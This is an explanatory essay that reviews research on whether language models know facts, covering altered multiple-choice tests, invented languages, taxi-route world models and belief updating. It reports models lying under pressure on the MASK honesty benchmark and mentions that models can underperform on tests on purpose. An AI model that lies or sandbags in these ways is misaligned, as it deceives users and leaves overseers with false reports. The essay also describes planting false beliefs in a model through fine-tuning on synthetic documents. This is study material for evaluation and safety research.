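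### Taking away the right answer

New versions of a problem are harder to produce automatically outside mathematics. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, found a method that works for almost any multiple-choice test. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. They tried this on MMLU and on a set of university-entrance questions that had never been public. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models they tested on the English versions.

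| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the smallest share of their original accuracy on MMLU. All five models lost less on the private exam than on MMLU. This could be because some MMLU questions had leaked into their training data, but the two exams also differ in subject and level.

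Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model can't pass the altered test from memory, because the right option no longer has any connection with the question. This is true of a model that has memorised which option goes with which question. But a model that remembers 714 as the product of 42 and 17 can choose "None of the other answers" because 714 isn't listed, without doing any arithmetic. A model can therefore pass by remembering the answer by rote, although on some accounts such memory is knowledge.

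Failing is also ambiguous. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from random choice among four options, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Exam writers often include "none of the others" as a filler option that is seldom correct, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned this from their training text. A model that avoids the option for this reason could know that every other option was wrong and still choose one of them.

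The pattern is similar in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same replacement in 68 medical exam questions, and a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now the right answer to each. The models could reason in writing before answering. DeepSeek-R1 gave 57 right answers, down from 63, o3-mini gave 54, down from 65, and Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, gave 29, down from 55.

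Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and explicitly told models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. To exclude questions a model couldn't answer, they looked only at those it had got right in every run of the original test. On these, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, did so 45.5% of the time.

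The error rate depends heavily on the instructions. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty for a wrong choice, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. Adding a sentence saying that there might be no valid option reduced the rate to 9.1%. That sentence contains no mathematics, so the improvement must come from how the model understood its task. Similarly, a student in an exam who works out 714 but finds only 704 and 741 among the options may assume a misprint and tick the nearest.

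The scoring could even make this sensible. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one cost 1, and abstaining earned nothing. A model that gives an option a probability p of counting as right expects

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

points from choosing it, which is positive whenever p is above 20%. If the models were weighing the odds in this way, they should have abstained more often when the penalty rose to 2 points, because the threshold then rises to 33%. But the rate of wrong choices hardly moved. For GPT-5-mini it was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% at penalties of half a point, 1 point and 2 points. A calculated gamble on misprints is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. A few may still be the fault of the questions, since Kim and Jung concede that some of the remaining options could be defensible.

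A human comparison group helps to distinguish a weakness in the model from a test that is hard for everyone. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* introduces a set of medical scenarios where the familiar response is wrong. OpenAI's o1 and models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, all since replaced, did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident.

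Models can also pass for the wrong reason. In *RealFin* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, researchers removed information needed for an answer and made "none of the above" the correct choice. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose it more than 85% of the time on the English questions, yet only 8% to 30% of their explanations supported the choice. These models may have learned to choose "none of the above" when a question looks odd. That habit would be more useful than always avoiding the option, but it would produce right answers only on tests where odd questions have no answer.

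### Languages that nobody has spoken

The tests so far alter material that appears many times in models' training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead invented rules for fictional languages, combining features that are rare or absent in real ones. They described the rules in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output. They challenged the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. "Stochastic parrot" is a popular name for this view, from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues.

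In each task, the likely continuation differs from the one that would follow the instructions. In one family of tasks, some prompts mention an unusual feature and others include an instruction to use it. A model that only echoed the words in its prompt would behave the same way in both cases. In another family, the model has to translate into a language whose correct sentences look nothing like ordinary text. Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 outputs for each rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, and Qwen with reasoning on and off.

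For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance was uneven, but Zimmerman and colleagues needed only some clear successes, because there would be none if the view they were attacking were right. An exact translation into a language with no existing texts is very unlikely to happen by accident, so one success is stronger evidence of ability than one mistake is of inability. The preprint covers only part of a planned set of 14 rules, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models can form some abstractions.

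This could still be a habit, only a broader one. The model could have learned a general routine for applying stated rules from the puzzles, ciphers, grammars of obscure languages and discussions of Elvish in its training text. Zimmerman and colleagues would not object, since they accept that everything a model does is pattern matching of some kind. But a routine that gives the right output for a rule nobody has written down before doesn't depend on a lucky match between a surface cue and the truth, as the surname habit does. The success doesn't show whether the model knows any particular fact, since a model could be excellent at following invented grammars and still guess birthplaces from surnames.

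### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A test can also keep the facts fixed and put the model in an unexpected situation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues did this with taxi routes. They trained models only on directions for journeys in Manhattan, each made up of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The training data included no map, but the models learned to propose legal turns nearly every time.

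Legal next moves alone don't show that the models had worked out the street plan, because such moves can be easy to produce without one. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns, a program that ignores the board and picks any column will almost always make a legal move, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same junction, a model that tracks its location should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different junctions, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. Models trained on the shortest routes often failed both tests. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by one model's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

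This incoherence caused failures when the models had to take detours. The researchers occasionally replaced a model's chosen turn with a different legal one, and the model had to continue from there. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from almost all to about two-thirds. Models trained on random walks through the city did much better, probably because their training data covered the streets from many more directions.

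A new driver who has memorised the way from the station to the airport knows that she should turn left at the bank, even if she gets lost when the road is closed. Getting lost shows only that she doesn't know the street plan. Similarly, the model's failures on detours count against the claim that it had learned a map. On the wider reading of safety, they also cast doubt on whether it knew the individual turns, because the same method fails in very similar cases. Training on sequences may still be able to produce a map, since a model of the same kind came much closer to one when trained on random journeys.

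The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tested whether a model trained on the motion of planets would also learn the force behind it. Kepler could describe how planets move before Newton explained the motion by a force. The researchers trained a model on simulated orbits from many solar systems until it predicted positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further on the forces acting on the planets and asked it to predict forces it hadn't seen. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to summarise them, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's, and a different one for different samples of solar systems.

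The experiment shows that excellent predictions of a planet's next position do not guarantee a usable law of gravitation. It is less clear whether the model lacks other knowledge of orbits, since Kepler knew a great deal about them without knowing Newton's law. The result also depends on the extra training, because a model might contain useful information about the masses and distances but not use it after seeing so few examples. In both studies, the researchers trained models for the purpose on a single kind of sequence. A chat model's training data also includes physics textbooks, so it can state Newton's law whether or not it uses that law to make predictions.

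### Changing the evidence

If a model believes something for reasons, new evidence should affect how strongly it believes it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with the standard probabilistic account of how this should work. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable:

P(H given E) > P(H).

Evidence counts against a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis less probable, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged. The researchers asked the models questions with and without a supporting passage and had them state their confidence in their answers.

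As expected, relevant passages raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average confidence on a set of science questions from 85% to 94%, and its accuracy from 67% to 84%. Irrelevant passages, which the researchers took from other questions, should have made no difference, but they lowered confidence to 71% and accuracy to 53%. GPT-4o's confidence varied less. On trivia questions, it was 91.5% without a passage, 93.3% with a relevant one and 87.8% with an irrelevant one.

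Misleading passages produced odder results. When GPT-3.5 Turbo saw false reasoning about mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93%. Kim and colleagues count this as a departure from the probabilistic account, but their measure makes it hard to tell. The account concerns the probability of one fixed hypothesis, whereas they recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If the passage persuaded the model to switch answers, its confidence in the first answer may have fallen, as the account requires. Someone who trusts a false newspaper report can likewise become confident of a falsehood while responding coherently to evidence.

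Kim and colleagues also wrote passages that reach the right answer by luck, for example through a guess or a vague memory. These passages raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the science questions from 67% to 85%, slightly more than the proper evidence did, while its stated confidence hardly changed. A benchmark that supplied such passages would record a large gain in accuracy, but on most accounts of knowledge the model would know little or nothing more, because its new right answers would rest on a poor basis.

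Models do well on tests of this kind by changing their answers when the evidence changes, whereas they did well on Xu and colleagues' stability tests by keeping their answers when other agents contradicted them. A program that repeated its prompt would follow every change of evidence, and one that ignored its prompt would resist all pressure, but neither would be responding to the quality of the evidence. Kim and colleagues found some sign that models do respond to that quality. The two models they tested stated higher confidence when a passage cited a reputable source or a controlled experiment than when it cited an anonymous post or a casual observation, though their accuracy didn't always improve as well. Both models are now old, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison on current ones.

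### Planting a false fact

To change what a model has learned, researchers can train it further on text that describes a different world. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they had another model write about 40,000 documents as if it were true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

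A model that only recited "450" when asked about cakes would not have learned much, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. First, they tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Next, they challenged the model by telling it that someone had just trained it on a falsehood, asking it to find the mistakes in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally the way it represented true statements.

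The models used most of the planted claims in indirect tasks, kept to them when challenged, and often tried to persuade their opponent in debates. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, asking the model to think for longer made almost no difference. When a claim was only stated in the prompt, however persuasively, the models used it well in the indirect tasks but often gave it up under pressure. A technique that directly edits a model's stored facts did badly throughout.

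The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. An ordinary probe for truth classified most planted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained specifically to tell planted falsehoods from truths, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may be able to distinguish a planted claim from a true one even if the model believes both. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have been responding to that difference.

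The study is good evidence that a model's answers depend on the text it learned from. It shows that a model can absorb a fact from documents and apply it in contexts where no document mentioned it, which a surname habit could not do. The resulting beliefs were general and stable, but they were all false. A model's answers are therefore only as sensitive to the truth as the text it learned from. The same would be true of a person brought up on false textbooks, so this is not a defect specific to language models.

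Training a model on the opposite of a fact it already gets right may not show whether it knew that fact. Suppose researchers trained a model on 40,000 documents saying that Lindgren grew up in Denmark, and it began to answer "Denmark". The new answer would come from a record that the researchers had put there. Before the training, the model might have had no record and guessed "Sweden" from her name. Nozick's condition holds the method fixed, but this experiment may have changed the method from guessing to using a record. Only retraining the model from scratch on altered text would avoid this problem.

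Training on separate documents for every claim is also slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between certain markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim between the markers, and then tested it on claims it hadn't seen. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The beliefs were weaker under challenge than those of models trained on a single claim.

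When the untrained model went along with a claim, it nearly always said that the information came from the prompt. This is good behaviour for most purposes, but Sutradhar and Roger count it as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. The model's low score therefore doesn't mean that it ignored the claims. They then rewarded the model for acting on claims without citing the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may have learned to behave as if it believed the claims. This is a clear case where success on a counterfactual test could come from a broader habit, in this case asserting whatever appears between the markers. They also looked for signs inside the model that it represented the claims as false and found none, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

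### Inherited constraint and live correction

Suppose a historian discovers next week that Lindgren was born in Norway, not Sweden. A model whose training has ended will still answer "Sweden" unless someone tells it or it can look things up. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, August 2026) builds a theory around this limitation. The facts can constrain a model's output through its training text, because the people who wrote that text observed things, checked records and corrected one another. Reynolds calls this inherited constraint "derivative answerability". It can be strong, but nothing that happens after training can strengthen or repair it.

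A live constraint lets a new discrepancy affect the current output. A model has one when it runs a program it has written and uses the error message to fix the mistake, but not when it writes the same program in one attempt, even if the program works. Reynolds reserves "corrective control" for systems that can both detect a new error and repair it, using a check sufficiently independent of whatever caused the error. A model that rereads its own answer may not qualify, since it could repeat the mistake. The system includes the tools, records and human reviewers connected to the model for the task, so the same model can have corrective control with a search engine and lack it without one.

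Reynolds distinguishes this from Nozick's account, which states conditions for knowing a particular proposition. Reynolds is concerned with the pattern of a system's successes and failures, and what would improve it. The two accounts overlap, but how much depends on the kind of fact. A birthplace never changes, so inherited constraint may be enough to meet Nozick's first condition. It isn't enough for the name of a town's mayor, which can change. If the mayor resigned yesterday, a model without a live source will still give the old name. Even when the model's answer is right, it would have given the same answer if the mayor had just resigned.

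The theory makes predictions that could fail. Comparing several answers from the same model should help most when the problem is incoherence, and access to documents should help most when the problem is a missing record. Training on human ratings should make a model more pleasant to talk to before it makes the model more accurate. If every addition improved every task about equally, Reynolds's distinctions would have no predictive value. A simpler rival explanation, that a system does better whenever it has more information relevant to the task, makes many of the same predictions. Reynolds therefore proposes a harder test, in which researchers fix the classification in advance and see whether it predicts the results of new combinations of tools and tasks better than the rival does. Nobody has run this test yet, and the theory so far rests on a single-author preprint.

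## Does the system use the fact when its purpose changes?

Unlike a counterfactual test, which changes the facts but keeps the task the same, a purpose-varied test changes what the model has to do with the same fact. Someone who knows that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden can say so in a quiz, decide which country's archives to search for her birth record, correct a pupil who wrote "Denmark", or keep the answer from a rival team. A habit of producing the right answer may work for only one kind of prompt. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" correctly but send a biographer to the archives in Copenhagen.

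A purpose-varied test checks whether an answer guides what the model does as well as what it says, as a belief would. It is a poor test of where the answer came from, because a model that guesses "Sweden" from the surname could also send the biographer to Sweden and hide its guess from the rival team as well as it could hide a stored fact.

Failure is hard to interpret too. A model that gives a wrong answer under a new purpose may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but be doing something other than what the researcher wanted.

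### What the model would do if it tried

Philosophers have long faced a similar problem with human abilities, since a good pianist who refuses to play can still play. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one of the philosophers' solutions to language models. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have the ability but fail because the room is badly lit. He may also succeed in good light without the ability, if he is sorting the vases by condition and the forgeries happen to be battered.

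Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. In their sense, a model tries to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They don't mean that the model has a will or makes an effort.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the researcher changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, it should give a different answer for 24 + 34 and the same answer when "plus" replaces the symbol. If the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer is still correct, but it won't change with the numbers, so it doesn't count as an attempt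 at addition. An evaluator discards such outputs and calculates the success rate on the rest. They warn that this rate means less when few attempts remain.

This account helps explain some familiar results. Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests greatly reduces how often it tries to comply, but may hardly affect how well it would do if it tried. A few worked examples in a prompt can help by showing the model which task to attempt.

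A system that always gives the sum plus one is a problem for the test for trying. It answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the question is worded, so it meets both conditions and counts as trying to add and failing. But it could equally be working out the sum in order to avoid it, and succeeding. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs a situation where the two goals lead to different outputs. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may never fully settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

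A second difficulty arises when a model never tries. If training left no prompt that could get a model to attempt hate speech, we might say that it had lost the ability, yet it could still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people, such as someone who can dance but becomes too nervous whenever she tries. One repair is to ask whether another available action would have the same result. A model trained never to name Lindgren's country of birth might still reveal it when asked to plan a visit to her childhood home.

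Even a successful attempt doesn't establish knowledge. Harding and Sharadin say it would be fair to credit Kevin with the ability to detect forgeries if he used a rule of thumb that worked for every vase. By the same reasoning, a model that used a good enough rule based on surnames might have the ability to name birthplaces even if its answers weren't sensitive to the truth.

### Five right out of a hundred

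A purpose-varied test is most useful when a system is reliably wrong. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing yields 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 5 is more than 4.5 standard deviations below that average. The probability of scoring 5 or lower by guessing is about one in 8.5 million, so something must be causing the system to avoid the right answers.

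Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake a deficit. In the Test of Memory Malingering, described in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, an examinee sees 50 line drawings and then has to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing. A much lower score suggests that the examinee recognises the drawings and is deliberately choosing the wrong ones.

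In *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, Tsuji (2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji laid out two small sets of coins and asked him which was worth more. The suspect chose the less valuable set in every one of more than ten trials. The probability of ten wrong answers in a row by chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Tsuji concluded that the suspect could do three-digit addition and was pretending otherwise.

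The result is strong evidence that the suspect could tell which set was worth more, but weaker evidence that he could add. In one trial he chose two 10-yen coins and a 50-yen coin over a 100-yen coin, and in another he chose three 10-yen coins over a 50-yen coin and a 1-yen coin. Both times, the more valuable set also contained the most valuable single coin, so he could have identified the right answer, and avoided it, by comparing single coins. Tsuji varied the position of the right answer and whether it had more coins, which rules out some simpler habits.

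A score close to chance doesn't prove ignorance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that checking for below-chance scores correctly clears about 95% of genuine performers but catches only 40% to 60% of feigners. Many of the feigners it misses deliberately mix right and wrong answers.

To study this strategy, Orthey and colleagues asked students with normal colour vision to feign red-green blindness. In each of 100 trials, the students saw a red and a green rectangle and had to select the green one. Thirty-seven of them took the standard version and tried to answer at random, and their total scores were indistinguishable from simulated guessing. The order of their answers exposed some of them, because people who imitate randomness switch between right and wrong answers too often (about 60% of the time,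 compared with 50% for real guessing). The researchers then told everyone that the assessment was over and asked them to identify the green rectangle honestly in 20 more trials. Nobody made a mistake, so changing the purpose of the task revealed an ability that the total scores had not shown.

Language models can also underperform on tests deliberately.

### Concealment or misconception?

A system that scores 5 out of 100 may tend to repeat popular misconceptions rather than be concealing what it knows, an explanation that is less likely for the students with the coloured rectangles. If each question includes a common mistake among its options, a system that always picks the most familiar claim will score far below chance. Avoiding one kind of option can have the same effect, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent avoidance of "None of the other answers" did.

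Language models do repeat misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a benchmark published in 2022, asks questions that invite common false beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that scores on it at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, but then rose with still larger models.

Asking the same questions under different goals can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose one system knows every answer but conceals most of them, while another sincerely picks the popular mistake on 95 questions and the right answer on 5. A researcher first gives both systems the ordinary test, then gives them a version in which the concealer has a reason to answer correctly, and finally tells them to choose a wrong option. The expected numbers of right answers are as follows.

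| Goal | Conceals the answer | Holds the misconception | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| A reason to answer correctly | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Choose a wrong option | 0 | about 32 | 25 |

The second system gives 32 right answers because, when told to be wrong, it avoids the option it takes to be right. On 95 questions that option is the popular mistake, and if the system picks at random from the other three, it will choose the right answer about a third of the time. The system that knows the answers can follow the instruction perfectly.

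Changing a system's goal can give stronger evidence that it has the answers than that it lacks them. If its score jumps from 5 to 100 when only the goal changes, it had access to the answers all along, provided the new instruction didn't contain them. If the score stays at 5, the system may not know the answers, or it may still have a reason to hide them. In intermediate cases, a model has the correct information but doesn't use it to answer ordinary questions. For example, it might repeat a misconception when asked plainly but give the right answer when asked what an expert would say.

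### Beliefs under pressure

Ren and colleagues' benchmark MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) varies the purpose on a large scale. It measures honesty, which earlier benchmarks had often confused with accuracy. A model that truthfully reports a mistaken belief is honest though inaccurate, while one that has the right answer but states a falsehood is dishonest even though its belief is accurate.

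The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Most concern a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. For each claim, people wrote a prompt that gives the model an incentive to say something false, for instance because the truth would be awkward in a press statement. Ren and colleagues then follow these steps:

- They give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, S.
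- They ask neutral questions about the same claim three times to find its belief, B. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions about related details.
- Another model works out which answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief.
- If S and B conflict, the response counts as a lie. Comparing B with the truth gives the model's accuracy.

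Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play, direct orders to lie, and prompts that offer supposed new evidence, which could change the model's belief. One of the six types of example puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so it needs no neutral questions. It tests honesty but not which facts are stored in the model.

They tested 30 models. The table gives the results for five of them, as percentages of the examples.

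| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

The smallest model lied least often but was also honest least often, because it usually evaded or had no consistent belief. The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so this model scores 86.9%, the highest of the five. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues removed the cases where a model had no belief, the second correlation was weaker but still negative.

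For the question of knowledge, it matters whether a model uses the fact when it produces the falsehood. A conflict between S and B doesn't show this. Some pressure prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains false claims, and it could continue in the same way without consulting any record of the truth. Likewise, a model asked for a flattering statistic could invent one. The invented figure would almost certainly differ from the real one, whether or not the model had stored the real one.

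Ren and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o recognised its lies. After it answered, they tried to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its persona, and asked whether its previous statement was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. This is good evidence that the fact was still available for a different purpose a moment later, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o had used the fact while writing the false statement, because it could have checked the statement only when asked.

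Later results show that the rate of lying differs greatly between models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that followed the two MASK stages with a question about honesty, and reports a rate of yielding to pressure of about 83%. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has an honesty score of 88.3%, although Code World Model and most of the other models score around 45%.

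Training can also reduce lying. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a method that halved the lie rate of two reasoning models on 300 MASK examples whose questions were not used in training. A variant of the method produced even lower rates in one of the models, QwQ, but under pressure 32% of that model's reasoning never finished and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had invented. A low lie rate can therefore come from a model that no longer works properly, so it needs checking against the share of honest answers.

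### Reasons and choices

A fact can also influence a model's choice differently from how the model reports. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, June 2026) compared the reasons models gave for their decisions with the features that best predicted those decisions. The term "superficial" comes from the view that having a belief means showing stable patterns of behaviour, whatever produces them.

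Each problem offered two options with four attributes rated low, medium or high. A model might have to choose the drug that would best improve patients' health over five years, given each drug's efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. Neither drug was better in every respect. Freedman and Toni wrote 400 training problems and 100 test problems about drugs, public policy and software. They presented each problem in four versions, combining two attribute orders with two option orders, and sampled every version three times. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each at two levels of reasoning.

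The training here was of a simple statistical formula, which they fitted separately to each model's choices in each theme. With the ratings coded as −1, 0 and 1, the formula is

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where each d is A's rating on an attribute minus B's, and each β is the weight that the attribute seems to have in the model's choices. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and A is high where B is low, efficacy contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 in favour of A. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is its "driver".

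The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on the test problems, so the models were not choosing arbitrarily. But when a model named the attribute that had mattered most, it named the driver only 61.0% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that named any attribute favouring its chosen option would often be right by luck. On the other hand, some of the mismatches were close calls. When the top two contributions were nearly equal, the stated reason differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases. When they were furthest apart, it differed in 11.0%. (For this comparison the researchers defined the driver by the choice the model had actually made.)

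A driver inferred from a formula isn't necessarily a cause, so Freedman and Toni also removed attributes from the problems. In the 314 cases where the stated reason and the driver differed, removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated reason changed it 36.0% of the time. When they instead set both options to "medium" on the attribute, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. The formula was the better guide to what affected the choice, though the stated reasons often mattered too.

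These problems had no correct answers, so the study doesn't test whether the models knew any facts. It does bear on accounts like Hila's, which require a knower to have access to the reasons behind a belief. If a model often misidentifies what drove a simple choice between two drugs, its explanation of a factual answer is weak evidence about how it reached that answer. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak, local form of belief, and they have not shown that the priorities extend beyond simple choices like these.

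### Stating a fact and acting on it

More studies have compared what models say with what they do on values than on facts. In the best factual example so far, Slocum and colleagues planted a false baking temperature in a model, and the model used it in tasks that never mentioned it. So a model can pass a test that varies the task's purpose without knowing the claim being tested, since a false claim can't be known.

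The same design would work for facts that a model learned in ordinary training, but a researcher would need to control for task difficulty. Suppose a model correctly states 90 out of 100 facts and acts on 60 of those 90 when the prompt doesn't include them. The researcher then repeats the tasks with the relevant fact in the prompt, and the model succeeds on the same 60 and on 25 of the other 30. In those 25 cases, the model could state the fact and could do the task, but didn't use the fact until the prompt supplied it. In the remaining 5, the task may have been too hard.

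Accounts of knowledge differ on how much the 25 failures count against it. A traveller may know that shops in Germany close on Sundays and still arrive on a Sunday without having bought food. On Piccinini and Hetherington's view, a knower must be able to use a representation to guide action when needed, so repeated failures to do so would be strong evidence against knowledge. Nozick's conditions concern whether a belief tracks the truth, so someone who forgets to apply a belief can still satisfy them.

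### Is it only role-play?

A sceptic might say that none of these shifts involves belief. Language models learn to continue many kinds of text, and chat models learn to follow instructions. If a prompt casts the model as a press officer with something to hide, the model may write a false statement simply because such a character would.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the honesty score of Llama-2-7B rose by 12.2 percentage points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8, although the instruction gave the models no new information about the claims. Models may also treat deception in a game differently from deception in a press statement. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as impostors in a social deduction game, where deceiving the other players is part of the role. The two measures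 had no statistically significant relation, and GPT-5 had a high honesty score but was about average as an impostor. With only 12 models, though, the comparison could easily have missed a real relation.

This is a serious objection to calling the outputs lies. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that conflicts with the speaker's belief and is meant to be believed. They build that intent into the scenarios but don't check for it in each response. But even if the model didn't lie, it could still know the truth, just as an actor who plays a flat-earther knows that the Earth is round.

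A more radical version of the objection also covers the neutral questions. MASK asks them with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so the answers may show only what a helpful assistant would say. On this view, the model switches between roles and has no beliefs of its own in any of them. But the instruction doesn't contain the US poverty rate in 2020. If the model consistently answers 11.4%, the role can explain why it gave the correct figure instead of a convenient one, but the figure must have come from somewhere else.

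Asking a model to hide facts while playing a role can provide similar evidence, if the test offers few enough options. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play a character who must hide where various authors were born, then asks where each author was born, with two countries to choose from. A model without the information would choose the right country about half the time. If the model almost never does, the role explains why it avoids the right answer, but it must still identify that answer using something that correlates with the truth, such as a record of the birthplace or the author's surname.

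The sceptic can still suppose that the model has a separate habit for each role. It may have learned a true sentence from encyclopaedias and a false one from advertisements, and the prompt may determine which it repeats. Two answers to two familiar kinds of prompt can't rule this out. The explanation becomes less plausible as researchers add purposes that are unlikely to have appeared in the training text, because each would need its own habit, whereas a single record of the fact could serve them all.

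## What can causal tests inside the model add?

Researchers can also look for that single record inside the model. A language model turns each word of a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal state at that word, and revises these lists over a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, and then a small network processes each word's list separately. The last word's list after the last layer determines the probability of every possible next word. So if the prompt is "Astrid Lindgren was born in", whatever makes "Sweden" likely must have reached the list for "in" by the last layer. Anyone with the model's weights can read the lists at any layer, or change one and see what happens to the answer.

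### Reading a state and changing it

A probe only reads. To build one for truth, researchers run many statements with known labels through a model, record the state at one word and layer, and fit a formula that predicts the labels. The formula is usually linear:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the numbers in the state, and the fitting sets the w's and b. A positive score means "true". The probe has no access to the statement itself, so if it does well on new statements, the state must carry information that goes with their truth.

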